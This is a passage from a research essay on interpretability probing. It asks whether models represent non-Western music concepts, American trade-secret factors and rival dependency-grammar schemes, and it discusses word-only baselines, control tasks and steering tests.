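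In Indian classical music, a raga is likewise more than a scale. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Discover* that ragas also differ in their ornaments, typical phrases and melodic movement, and that two ragas can share much of their pitch material. Their classifiers repeatedly confuse the ragas Bhopali and Shuddha Kalyan, which ascend in similar ways. SynTheory's scale clips run straight up or down in notes of fixed pitch, which leaves out most of what would distinguish two such ragas. Averaging activations over time does little harm for a repeated chord, but for a melody it discards the order of the notes unless the individual activations already encode it.

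### Scores on other traditions

In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) probed five audio models on six collections of recordings: two of mainly Western music, one of Greek folk music, one of Turkish makam, and two of Indian classical music (northern, or Hindustani, and southern, or Carnatic). Each recording has tags, such as an instrument or a genre, and the probe predicts which tags apply. One of the models, MERT-95M, learned from mostly Western music by filling in masked stretches of sound.

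In *CultureMERT*, Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025) then trained the same model further, without tags, on 650 hours of recordings: 200 hours each of Turkish, Hindustani and Carnatic music and 50 of Greek. The table gives AUC in percent, so 50 is chance. VGG-ish is a much smaller network trained directly on each collection's tags.

| Collection | VGG-ish | MERT-95M (Papaioannou and colleagues) | MERT-95M (Kanatas and colleagues) | CultureMERT |
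|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagnaTagATune (Western) | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| FMA-medium (Western) | 88.9 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Lyra (Greek) | 81.0 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Turkish makam | 87.0 | 88.2 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| Hindustani | 84.8 | 86.6 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Carnatic | 73.9 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 79.2 |

In both studies, MERT-95M does best on the Western collections and worst on Carnatic music. Papaioannou and colleagues see the same general decline in the other models and conclude that the models' representations favor Western music. One conference reviewer, whose comments appear alongside their paper, objected that the non-Western collections might simply be harder.

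The VGG-ish results support the reviewer. That network had no Western training to bias it, yet its score still drops by 17 points between MagnaTagATune and Carnatic music, compared with 9.5 for MERT-95M. MERT's advantage over it is largest on Carnatic music. The best evidence against the reviewer comes from a test with only three labeled examples per tag, where the largest model, Qwen2-Audio, was far ahead of VGG-ish on FMA-medium, but VGG-ish beat all five larger models on Turkish makam. Some Western bias seems likely to me from the training data alone, but we can't tell from these scores how large it is.

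The tags are another obstacle. The FMA-medium tags are all genres, but the Turkish tags mix makam with instruments and usul (rhythmic cycles), and the Indian tags mix raga with instruments, musical forms and tala (the Indian rhythmic cycles). MERT-95M averaged 81 on the Carnatic tags. A probe could reach that average by scoring, for example, 95 on ten tags for instruments and forms and 67 on ten tags for raga and tala, or the reverse. Another reviewer asked for scores tag by tag, which would show where the model does well.

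CultureMERT improves tagging on the four non-Western collections by an average of 4.9 points across AUC and a second measure, with almost no loss on the Western ones. It is less clear what the model learned. Kanatas and colleagues also trained versions on one tradition at a time. Training on Turkish music raised the makam score from 83.2 to 88.7, but training on Carnatic music raised it to 88.4, and 50 hours of Greek music raised it to 86.7. Kanatas and colleagues point to features that Turkish and Carnatic music share, such as small intervals and improvisation. The model might equally have adapted to instruments or recording conditions that are rare in its original training data.

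The two columns for MERT-95M also differ, by 5 points on makam and 6 on Carnatic music, although both teams started from the same published model. The teams processed the audio and read out the activations differently, and on Carnatic music this made more difference than 650 hours of further training.

### Testing for raga alone

Singh and colleagues come closer to a direct test of raga. They ran 30-second clips of 12 Hindustani ragas through MERT, CultureMERT and a small network, then clustered each model's activations without using the raga labels. The small network's clusters matched the ragas best on every measure.

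The larger models may still contain information about raga despite this result. The small network had a large advantage because it had learned to classify these 12 ragas from these same clips. Clustering also picks up whatever varies most in the activations. If that is the singer's voice, the clusters will follow singers even when a probe could decode the raga. A fairer test would train one probe per model on raga labels and score it on performers who weren't in its training data, because clips from one concert share a voice and a room as well as a raga.

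Even a good score on such a test would need interpretation. *Critiquing Task- versus Goal-oriented Approaches* (2022) questions whether a model that recognizes the mode of a makam piece has learned the melodic analysis that the task is supposed to measure. A probe might score well by using only which pitches are most common and ignoring how the melody moves between them.

### Making better test material

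The simplest change is to have the probe predict an interval's size in cents instead of its name. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, found that relative pitch is approximately linear in the activations of CLAP, a model that links sounds to text. A researcher could train such a probe on whole semitones and test it at 150 cents. This avoids forcing a name on the interval, but it doesn't reveal categories. In the toy example, a probe that reads the first entry would report 150 cents for both models. To find Model B's extra category, the researcher would have to play intervals in steps of perhaps 10 cents and measure how far the activation moves at each step. A sudden jump after small movements would suggest a boundary between categories.

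Researchers can also label the same sounds under more than one tradition and train a probe for each set of labels. The labels can be mode names or other features, such as the characteristics that Hindustani theory uses to define a raga. *Computational Raga Recognition* (2026) computes these characteristics from a recording, though so far only for the raga Yaman. Labeling ragas also requires knowing the tonic, the reference note against which listeners hear the others. *Exploring Music Representation Learning for Detection of Finer-Grained Details* (2026) tests ways to classify the tonic automatically.

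Expert musicians can catch mistakes that formulas miss, such as a synthetic phrase that is in the right scale but breaks the rules of the raga, or two clips with different labels that are the same thing played in two regional styles. If several experts label the clips independently, how often they agree also indicates how accurate a probe can reasonably be expected to be. For some questions, ordinary listeners may be a better reference. *Cross-Cultural Music Similarity* (2026) collected judgments from 125 of them on 1,130 pairs of recordings.

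A synthetic clip can isolate one property but tends to lose the ornaments. A recording keeps them, but it also reflects the performer, the instrument and the room. Editing recordings gives some of the benefits of both. A researcher could train a probe on performances of rast, then raise only the third and seventh scale degrees of a new performance by 50 cents, to where they would be in a major scale. If the probe still classifies the result as rast, its output probably depends on the instrument, the style or the shape of the melody. Smoothing out the ornaments without changing the tuning would test whether the probe responds to the ornaments, which are the other half of the definition.

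## Reading a positive result: the case of American trade-secret law

With music, the main problem was what a Western list of labels leaves out. A different problem arises when a researcher finds every concept on the list. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) decoded all 26 concepts on their list, taken from American trade-secret law, in each of the three language models they tested. But a classifier given only the words of the test passages, and no activations, also scored almost perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the models divide up such disputes as American lawyers do.

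### Where the 26 factors come from

American courts follow precedent, so a court should decide a new case as earlier courts decided similar ones. But similar cases can have very different facts. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile, since all of them were dangerous but didn't look it.

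In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that compared trade-secret cases by abstractions of this kind. It described 33 cases on 13 dimensions. In principle a dimension is a scale from facts that favor the plaintiff (the company whose secret was allegedly taken) to facts that favor the defendant, but most of HYPO's had only one or two points. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to argue from precedents. They analyzed 148 cases and replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, typical patterns of fact that strengthen one side's case. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), 13 factors favor each side, and CATO draws largely on the Restatement of Torts, a scholarly summary of American case law.

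Factors make it easy to compare cases. Suppose the plaintiff won an earlier case in which the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), the plaintiff had taken security measures (F6) and the two products were identical (F18). The new case has F6 and F18 but no agreement, and anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart (F16). The plaintiff will cite the earlier case because of the two shared factors. The defendant will reply that the plaintiff's position is weaker this time because F4 is missing and F16 is new. CATO taught students to find such differences and to play them down when another factor supports the same intermediate conclusion.

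*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) also lists the reason behind each factor, and several of these reasons treat the secret as property. For example, disclosing the secret in negotiations (F1) counts against the plaintiff because the plaintiff "gave his property away".

In CATO, labeling a case also settles some questions that HYPO left to the argument. HYPO recorded how many outsiders had learned a secret and placed security measures on an eight-point scale. CATO records only whether a factor is present or absent, so the person who analyzes the case decides where security measures stop helping the defendant and start helping the plaintiff. A probe trained on CATO's labels learns that cut-off as if it were a fact about the dispute.

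### Finding all 26

Real cases usually contain several factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a passage only if it contained its intended factor and no others except those that followed from it. This left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. Human checks of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

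They fed the passages to Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, which are small by current standards, and recorded activations at three layers of each. For each factor, they trained a linear probe on about half the passages and tested it on the rest. At the best of the three layers, the AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model.

They then tested whether one or a few SAE features would be enough. For each factor, they ranked all the features at a layer by how well each separated the training passages, then trained a new classifier on only the best one or the best five. The average AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer was as follows.

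| Classifier's input | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random SAE features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At the best layer, single features scored from 0.86 for the use of restricted materials (F14) to 1.00 for deception (F26).

Some factors shared a feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature did best for F16, that the information *could* be learned by reverse engineering, and F25, that the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it. The difference matters legally but hardly affects the AUC. Suppose a feature responded equally to every passage about reverse engineering and to nothing else. If F16 has an average number of passages, they make up about 3.5 percent of the negative examples for F25. The feature would rank F25 passages above the other 96.5 percent and tie with the F16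 passages, for an AUC of 0.965 + 0.035/2, or about 0.98. A feature that doesn't distinguish the two factors could therefore beat the real feature's 0.951 for F25. The probes on full activations scored too high to be missing the distinction in this way, although they may have relied only on a word like "could".

Zhang and Ashley also tested whether the choice of features was stable. For Qwen3-8B, they resampled the training passages three times and chose five features each time. They then compared the sets in pairs, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. Two sets with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, and two with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The average score reached the threshold of 0.6 for 22 of the 26 factors. For the other four, ten more rounds of resampling kept selecting from the same eight or nine features, and the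 classifiers remained accurate. The selection is fairly stable for this SAE and this set of passages, but a different SAE or passages by a different author could change it.

### The words alone are enough

The word-only classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives each word or pair of adjacent words in a passage the weight

(times it occurs in the passage) × log(number of passages / number of passages that contain it)

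so that words found in few passages count for more. The classifier adds up the weights, multiplied by coefficients it has learned, and has no other information.

This works here because different passages can contain the same stock phrases. Zhang and Ashley print four passages for F19, the absence of security measures, to show how much the industry, the type of information and the style vary, yet three of them contain the words "on a shared drive with no access controls". The same procedure produced both halves of the data, so phrases like this one can appear in both, even though no whole passage does.

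The probe may be doing something similar. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over a passage's tokens, apart from the first, and for a linear probe

w · (average of the activations) = average of (w · each activation)

The probe in effect scores every token and averages the scores. If a token's score depended only on the word itself, the probe would be a word counter. But activations also carry information from earlier in the passage, so the probe could be using more than word counts. When both classifiers are close to perfect, comparing them can't show whether it is. Zhang and Ashley say their probes show that factor information is readable but don't separate it from the wording.

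The SAE results have the same weakness. A feature that responds to the phrase "reverse engineer" would do well on F16. Five random features are also a poor comparison for the best of 16,384 or more. A better comparison would be the best single word or word pair for each factor, selected in the same way.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline without access to activations. How much a probe adds to such a baseline depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifying texts by their words alone gave an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For whether a text is positive or negative, words alone gave 0.83 and a method using activations gave 0.97, because a phrase like "not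 bad" is praise even though it contains a negative word.

A text's words can even predict a label better than a model's activations do. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, probed 22 models for how strong the evidence behind a medical claim was. The probes' median AUC was 71.8 percent, against 78.9 for TF-IDF, which uses only word frequencies. The 20,611 claims had grades from three grading systems, which Tayebi Arasteh converted to a common scale. Probes trained on claims from two systems scored 52.0 on claims from the third, about chance. Each system graded a different kind of source, so the probes had probably learned the sources' vocabulary. The models might still represent strength of evidence in a way these labels didn't reveal.

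### Why almost any consistent labeling can be decoded

A probe can fit labels that mean nothing. Suppose it has to give every positive training passage a score of 1 and every negative one a score of −1. Writing xᵢ for the activation of passage i and tᵢ for its target, the weights must satisfy

w · xᵢ = tᵢ for every i

This gives one equation per passage and one unknown per entry of the activation. If there are at least as many entries as passages, and no passage's activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any targets.

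If two passages have activations (1, 2) and (3, 1), a probe can fit any labeling of them. Weights of (−0.6, 0.8) give scores of 1 and −1, which label the first passage positive and the second negative. Weights of (0.2, 0.4) give both passages a score of 1, which labels both positive. Reversing the signs of the weights produces the other two labelings. Zhang and Ashley had 3,932 training passages. If each passage's activation had 4,096 entries, a common size, a probe could typically fit all 2³⁹³² possible labelings.

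Their scores come from new passages, which rules out this kind of memorizing. If someone had labeled each passage by tossing a coin, the probe would have an AUC of about 0.5 on the test half. But labels that follow anything recurring in the text do carry over to new passages, whether or not they make sense. For example, we could define a factor that no lawyer would recognize, present if the defendant bribed an employee, the information concerned customers and suppliers, or the plaintiff was the only manufacturer. The average activations for the 26 factors are only 26 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so by the same argument a linear probe can separate any selection of them from the rest. If the passages lie close enough to their averages, the probe will work on new passages too. There are about 67 million (2²⁶ − 2) such selections, and a high AUC would support most of them as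 strongly as it supports CATO's.

The single-feature result is more informative in this respect. My invented factor would probably need three features, one for each of its parts. For a CATO factor, one feature is often nearly enough, which suggests that the factor, or its typical wording, corresponds to something the SAE learned without legal labels.

### Tests that wording alone can't pass

Random labels can also measure how much a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. Adding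 a hidden layer raised accuracy on the random tags to 92.8 percent but barely changed accuracy on the real ones (97.3 percent).

The method must be adapted for legal passages. Each passage occurs only once, so a random label for it can't carry over to the test, and the labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one random label to all activations from the same position in a model's reasoning. In the trade-secret corpus, a researcher could assign random labels to industries or stock phrases. If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real factors, we would have reason to suspect that wording explains its success on the factors.

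The gap between the real and control scores is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike natural language, because it always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, although "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

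Pairs of passages with the same words and different legal facts would be a more direct test. Consider these two:

- Arden sued Belmont. Arden locked its formula away; Belmont did not.
- Arden sued Belmont. Belmont locked its formula away; Arden did not.

The plaintiff took security measures in the first passage but not in the second, so F6 applies to the first and F19 to the second. Both passages contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that counts single words must give them equal scores. Some word pairs differ, such as "Arden locked", but they don't help if the companies' names and roles vary between examples. Zhang and Ashley propose passages of this kind, for example ones in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. Researchers will probably have to write them for the purpose, since Tayebi Arasteh looked for near-identical medical claims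 with different grades and found almost none.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) includes such a test of probes for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for the best word-based classifier. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5 percent and the best text classifier to 38.6 percent. The probe had relied partly on surface cues, but clearly not on them alone.

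Real court opinions would also be harder because they are long, several factors occur together, and the parties dispute the facts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word classifier trained on synthetic text did significantly worse than a probe on separate evaluation data, so testing on different material can reveal a difference between the two methods. Zhang and Ashley could run their probes and TF-IDF classifier unchanged on judicial opinions. They could compare the results with those in *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text*, where Falakmasir and Ashley classified real trade-secret decisions by factor using models based on word frequencies.

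### From decodable to used

Even if a probe passed all these tests, the model might not use the factor. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives a clear example of a model containing information that is no use for its task. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 81.0 percent accuracy, compared with 81.1 percent for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with, since accuracy fell to around 62 percent when the researchers started from random ones.

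To test whether a model uses the factors, a researcher has to change its activations and see how its output moves. Each factor in CATO is a reason for one side to win, so strengthening the direction for security measures should make the model more likely to predict a win for the plaintiff, and strengthening the direction for reverse engineering should make it less likely. With 13 factors on each side, this gives 26 predictions, which a researcher could test using random directions as a baseline. The experiment would also test whether the model represents which side each factor favors, a part of the concept that the probes didn't cover. The probes were trained on whether a pattern of facts was present, and a model could recognize all 26 patterns without treating any of them as a reason for either side to win.

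The experiment could well fail. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined directions that distinguish kinds of error in a medical language model. Removing three of them cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent, but adding them during a run did not reliably change the model's behavior. Tayebi Arasteh likewise found that steering along the evidence-strength direction affected a model's stated certainty no more than steering along a random one. Removing a direction instead may leave a second copy of the concept in place. The title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) suggests training a new probe afterwards to see whether it can still find the concept.

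### The same disputes under another legal tradition

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have looked for civil-law, Islamic or Chinese legal concepts in a model's activations. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses 304 questions, each with one correct answer under Islamic finance standards and another under Western rules. If a customer pays late, for example, the Islamic standard prescribes a penalty that goes to charity, while the American rule allows late fees and interest. Each question also has a wrong Islamic answer and a wrong Western one. The wrong answers keep the citations and tone of the right ones, so vocabulary is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

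When the user asked for a Shariah-compliant option, two large open-weight models chose an Islamic answer about 97 percent of the time, but 57 percent of one model's Islamic answers and 66 percent of the other's were wrong. Elbadry and colleagues took questions on which a cue had moved a model from the right Western answer to the wrong Islamic one. They copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying early layers had no effect. Copying later layers restored the Western answer in 59 to 100 percent of cases, starting between 55 and 84 percent of the way through the network, depending on the model and the cue. The experiment shows where a model settles on an answer, but not whether it represents any particular concept of Islamic law.

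Other work tests only models' answers or could supply labels. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that six of nine models accepted misleading assumptions about Islamic law more than 40 percent of the time. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions on which all four options are correct, each according to a different school of law. To give such a question a single Islamic label, a researcher would have to choose a school, and *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026) notes that every school has its own systematic set of concepts. For Chinese law, *JUREX-4E* (2025) provides expert annotations based on the four elements into which Chinese theory traditionally divides a crime.

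For trade secrets, a civil-law scheme would start from the conditions in a statute. Under Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019, information qualifies only if it is secret and valuable for that reason, its holder has taken appropriate steps to protect it, and there is a legitimate interest in secrecy. Consider three companies:

- Company A locks up its recipe but gives copies to a supplier with no confidentiality agreement.
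- Company B locks up nothing and tells no outsiders.
- Company C locks up its recipe and tells no outsiders.

In CATO, A and C share the factor for security measures, and B has the opposite one. A German court might find that only C took appropriate steps, so the two schemes would disagree about whether A resembles B or C. A researcher could have German and American lawyers independently label many such disputes, with the wording balanced, and measure whether the model's activations for A are closer to those for B or for C. Training one probe per scheme would probably show only that both schemes can be decoded, so a fair comparison needs further controls, as in work on rival theories of grammar.

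Trade secrets may not be the best subject for this, because an international agreement, TRIPS, has brought national definitions close together. The two styles of reasoning also overlap. Bench-Capon recounts that many European researchers saw rules and precedents as opposed until Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to write a set of precedents as rules with priorities among them. A simpler first experiment would stay within the American tradition and label the same passages by HYPO's eight-point scale for security measures and by CATO's two factors. If activations changed steadily along the scale, with no jump where CATO divides it, the dividing line would come from the labels rather than the model.

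## Comparing two theories on the same model: the case of grammar

In 2020, linguists compared two theories of grammar on the same model, which has yet to be done for German and American trade-secret law. Grammar suits this kind of comparison well because a program can convert some annotation schemes into others. Researchers can then label the same sentences under both schemes, so a difference in scores can't come from the choice of examples.

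### One sentence, two trees

A dependency tree links every word of a sentence except one, the root, to another word called its head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a project that annotates many languages in a uniform way, links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to one another. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) more often makes function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries, the heads. The two schemes differ on two words of "The dog chased the cat from the room":

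| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| dog | chased | chased |
| cat | chased | chased |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

In both trees, "chased" is the root and each "the" depends on the noun after it. In "The dog has chased the cat", the root is still "chased" in UD but "has" in SUD.

UD's choice makes trees more alike across languages. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives the Finnish equivalent, *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*, where an ending on the word for "room" means "from". The sentence has no preposition, so the tree is the same in both schemes. SUD is meant to highlight such differences between languages, and UD to minimize them.

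### The structural probe

A chord probe reads one activation and returns one label. Trees are about pairs of words, so in 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which computes a distance between two words u and v:

d(u, v) = ‖B(h(u) − h(v))‖²

Here h(u) and h(v) are the words' activations at one layer, and B is a linear map. Training adjusts B to make d(u, v) as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the annotated tree.

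Squared distances suit trees because they add up over perpendicular steps, as edge lengths do along a path in a tree. If "chased" is at (0, 0), "room" at (1, 0) and "from" at (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 between "chased" and "room", 1 between "room" and "from", and 2 between "chased" and "from", as in the UD tree. Swapping the positions of "room" and "from" gives the SUD distances. The linear map that sends (x, y) to (x, x − y) makes this swap, so a probe could read either tree from the same three activations. Both schemes can therefore be decodable at once, but a single B for one scheme may work better on thousands of new sentences than a single B for the other.

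Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so a second linear map, trained separately, estimates each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined distances and depths. They took the shallowest word as the root, allowed links only from shallower to deeper words, and used an algorithm to pick the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of words with the correct head. A perfect UD tree for the example would score 75 percent against SUD, because two of the eight words have different heads in SUD.

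### UD against SUD in 13 languages

Kulmizev and colleagues tested BERT and ELMo, two early language models much smaller than current ones. For each of 13 languages, they trained probes on every layer using both the UD and SUD versions of a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with trees.

On average UD scored higher from BERT's third layer on. Its lead was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe read a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the lead exceeded 10 points. In Basque, Turkish and, less clearly, Finnish, SUD scored higher, mostly in the first four and last two layers. Around layers 7 and 8, where the probes worked best, SUD's lead in these languages was small or almost gone. (The paper is inconsistent about Turkish. Its conclusion reports no clear preference, and one passage appears to give scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.)

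Two controls make it less likely that the gap between the schemes comes from treebank size or from SUD trees simply being harder to learn. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, left the gap almost unchanged. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which adjust BERT itself instead of only reading its representations. These averaged 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, an insignificant difference.

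SUD trees may be easier to learn than UD trees. Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021), in *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, trained five parsers on the UD and SUD versions of 21 treebanks, and 46 of the 58 significant differences favored SUD. Part of the reason may be that SUD has fewer types of link to learn, 25 against 36 in one English treebank. The structural probe doesn't use link types, so having fewer of them can't have affected the result for BERT.

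### The height of the trees

SUD trees also tend to be taller than UD trees. In the example, the longest path down from the root has two links in UD ("chased", "room", "the") and three in SUD ("chased", "from", "room", "the"). Across the 13 languages, the average height is 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD. Converting from UD to SUD raises the average from 4.40 to 8.18 in Japanese, but only from 3.01 to 3.37 in Turkish. UD's lead tends to be larger in languages where the conversion adds more height, with a correlation of 0.82.

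So BERT may organize sentences around content words, or the structural probe may just do badly on tall trees. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that the probe is at least partly responsible. In Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a larger BERT, the probe's accuracy fell as words got further apart and links got deeper. At a depth of ten, it did about as well as plain distances between activations, which involve no training. Ordinary parsers don't seem to have this problem, since Tuora and colleagues found no significant relation between the extra depth of SUD trees and parsing scores.

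A breakdown by type of word gives UD some support. The phrase "from the room" could also describe the cat, so a parser has to decide which word it modifies. That decision determines the head of "from" under SUD and the head of "room" under UD. If UD only moved the difficulty from prepositions to nouns, nouns should score lower under UD, but Kulmizev and colleagues found no such drop. Tree height could still explain this, because nouns inside these phrases sit one level deeper in SUD.

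A researcher could measure the effect of tree height by inventing two schemes that have no linguistic merit because they choose heads by random rankings of the parts of speech. One scheme's trees would be as flat as UD's, and the other's would be as tall as SUD's. If the flat scheme also beat the tall one by about 4 points, height alone could explain UD's lead.

### Other ways of reading the model

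Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, got the opposite result with BERT without training a probe. Attention gives each pair of words a weight, and they looked for the tree with the greatest total weight. To filter out links unrelated to grammar, they replaced one word at a time with others that fit, such as "kids" with "girls", and averaged the weights over the new sentences. On 1,000 English sentences, the resulting trees contained 59.0 percent of the SUD links and 46.4 percent of the UD links. The gap was almost as large without the substitutions (56.0 to 44.3 percent).

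Jian and Reddy suggest that their method and the structural probe may recover different kinds of information. Tree shape could also affect the result, this time in SUD's favor, because SUD links tend to be shorter. In the example, SUD links "chased" to "from", three words away, while UD links it to "room", five words away. If attention tends to be stronger between nearby words, it will produce trees that look like SUD whatever the model has learned about grammar. Either way, the claim that "BERT's syntax resembles UD" is incomplete unless it specifies how the syntax was extracted.

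No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison across many languages in a large current model. The nearest recent work looks for distinctions that UD distances leave out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then applied them to questions like these:

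- What did she see him eat?
- What did she think he ate?
- What did she expect him to eat?

By their count, the eater and the eating are one link apart in all three questions. Yet in every model, at most layers, the probe put "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat" in the first question, and put "him" and "eat" further apart in the third. Chen and Chin explain this with phases, units of structure in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory. To do so, they have to add the assumption that words inside one completed phase have more similar activations.

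The greater distance in the third question is weak evidence for phases, because the word "to" comes between the two words and UD's guidelines normally make "him" the object of "expect", so "him" is two links from "eat". Chen and Chin checked their distances with a parser that follows a slightly different scheme. Their intervention is more convincing. They replaced the activation at a verb like "expect" with one from a verb like "think", without changing the words of the question, and in 8 of 13 models all the measured distances moved as predicted. The models evidently distinguish these types of clause in a way that UD distances don't capture, but many theories besides Minimalism distinguish them too.

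### A procedure for comparing schemes

These studies suggest how to compare any two schemes:

1. **Label the same inputs under both.** Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, note that fixed rules convert SUD to UD and back. Most theories are not so close. Kulmizev and Nivre describe conversion between grammatical frameworks as usually approximate, with some information lost, so annotators may have to label everything twice.
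2. **Give both probes the same capacity, training examples and choice of layers.** Reading only one layer can favor a scheme. In Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, a probe for the roles in an event (who did what to whom) drew on different layers of BERT depending on the scheme that supplied the labels.
3. **Equalize the number of classes.** Kuznetsov and Gurevych's three schemes had 5, 23 and 189 labels in English, and the probe scored 96, 94 and 92 percent. The scores fall as the labels multiply, so they don't rank the theories. A researcher could merge the finer labels or compare single distinctions.
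4. **Test whether one scheme is simply easier to learn.** For trees, this means training full parsers. For labels on texts, a classifier that sees only the words is a useful addition.
5. **Score the disputed cases separately.** Where two schemes assign the same label, the model can't favor either.
6. **Repeat the comparison in several languages or traditions.** An English-only study would have missed Basque.

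Besides collecting data, the last step requires checking how the data splits words and where its labels came from. Buzaaba and colleagues built SUD treebanks for nine African languages, and argue that SUD fits many Bantu languages better because it can make separate tense markers the heads. But the Efik team split *emetem* ("you had cooked it") into a pronoun, a tense marker and a verb root, whereas the isiXhosa team kept such verbs whole. Only a marker that counts as a word can be a head, so how a team splits verbs partly determines how much UD and SUD differ in a language. The origin of the labels also matters. Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared role schemes and found that the German version of PropBank, which had been converted from FrameNet annotations, behaved like FrameNet, a rival scheme.

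A second scheme can serve as a check even when the aim isn't to decide which scheme is better. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) tests a claim about the distances between linked words under both UD and SUD, on the reasoning that a real pattern should hold even when the schemes choose different heads.

### Moral theories and scales

The same steps would work for Moral Foundations Theory and the theory of morality as cooperation. No rule converts one theory's labels into the other's, so annotators trained in each theory would label the same few thousand descriptions of acts. The theories have nearly the same number of classes, six and seven, but each needs an extra class for acts that fit none of its own. Dropping those acts, such as eating pork, would remove cases that distinguish the theories.

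Suppose the probes score 85 percent for the moral foundations and 78 for cooperation, while classifiers given only the words score 82 and 60. The activations then add 3 points over the words alone for the foundations and 18 for cooperation. This would, if anything, favor the cooperation theory, even though the foundations have the higher probe score. The researcher should then repeat the test on descriptions that speakers of several languages wrote themselves, since a translation of an English text may carry over distinctions that English makes with words such as "fair".

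For tuning, we could compare the major scale with rast, the Arabic and Turkish mode whose third and seventh notes are 50 cents lower. We would label every pitch in the octave with the nearest note of each scale. Both scales have seven notes, so the two labelings have the same number of classes. The border between the second and third notes, for example, is at 300 cents for the major scale and 275 for rast. The labelings disagree on four bands of 25 cents, or 100 of the octave's 1200 cents. A probe that followed the major scale exactly would still be right about 92 percent of the time under rast labels, so overall accuracy would hide most of the difference.

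If one scale does clearly better within those bands, that would suggest that the activations jump near its borders. A tie would suggest that they change smoothly with pitch and that neither scale describes a category in the model.

### What winning means

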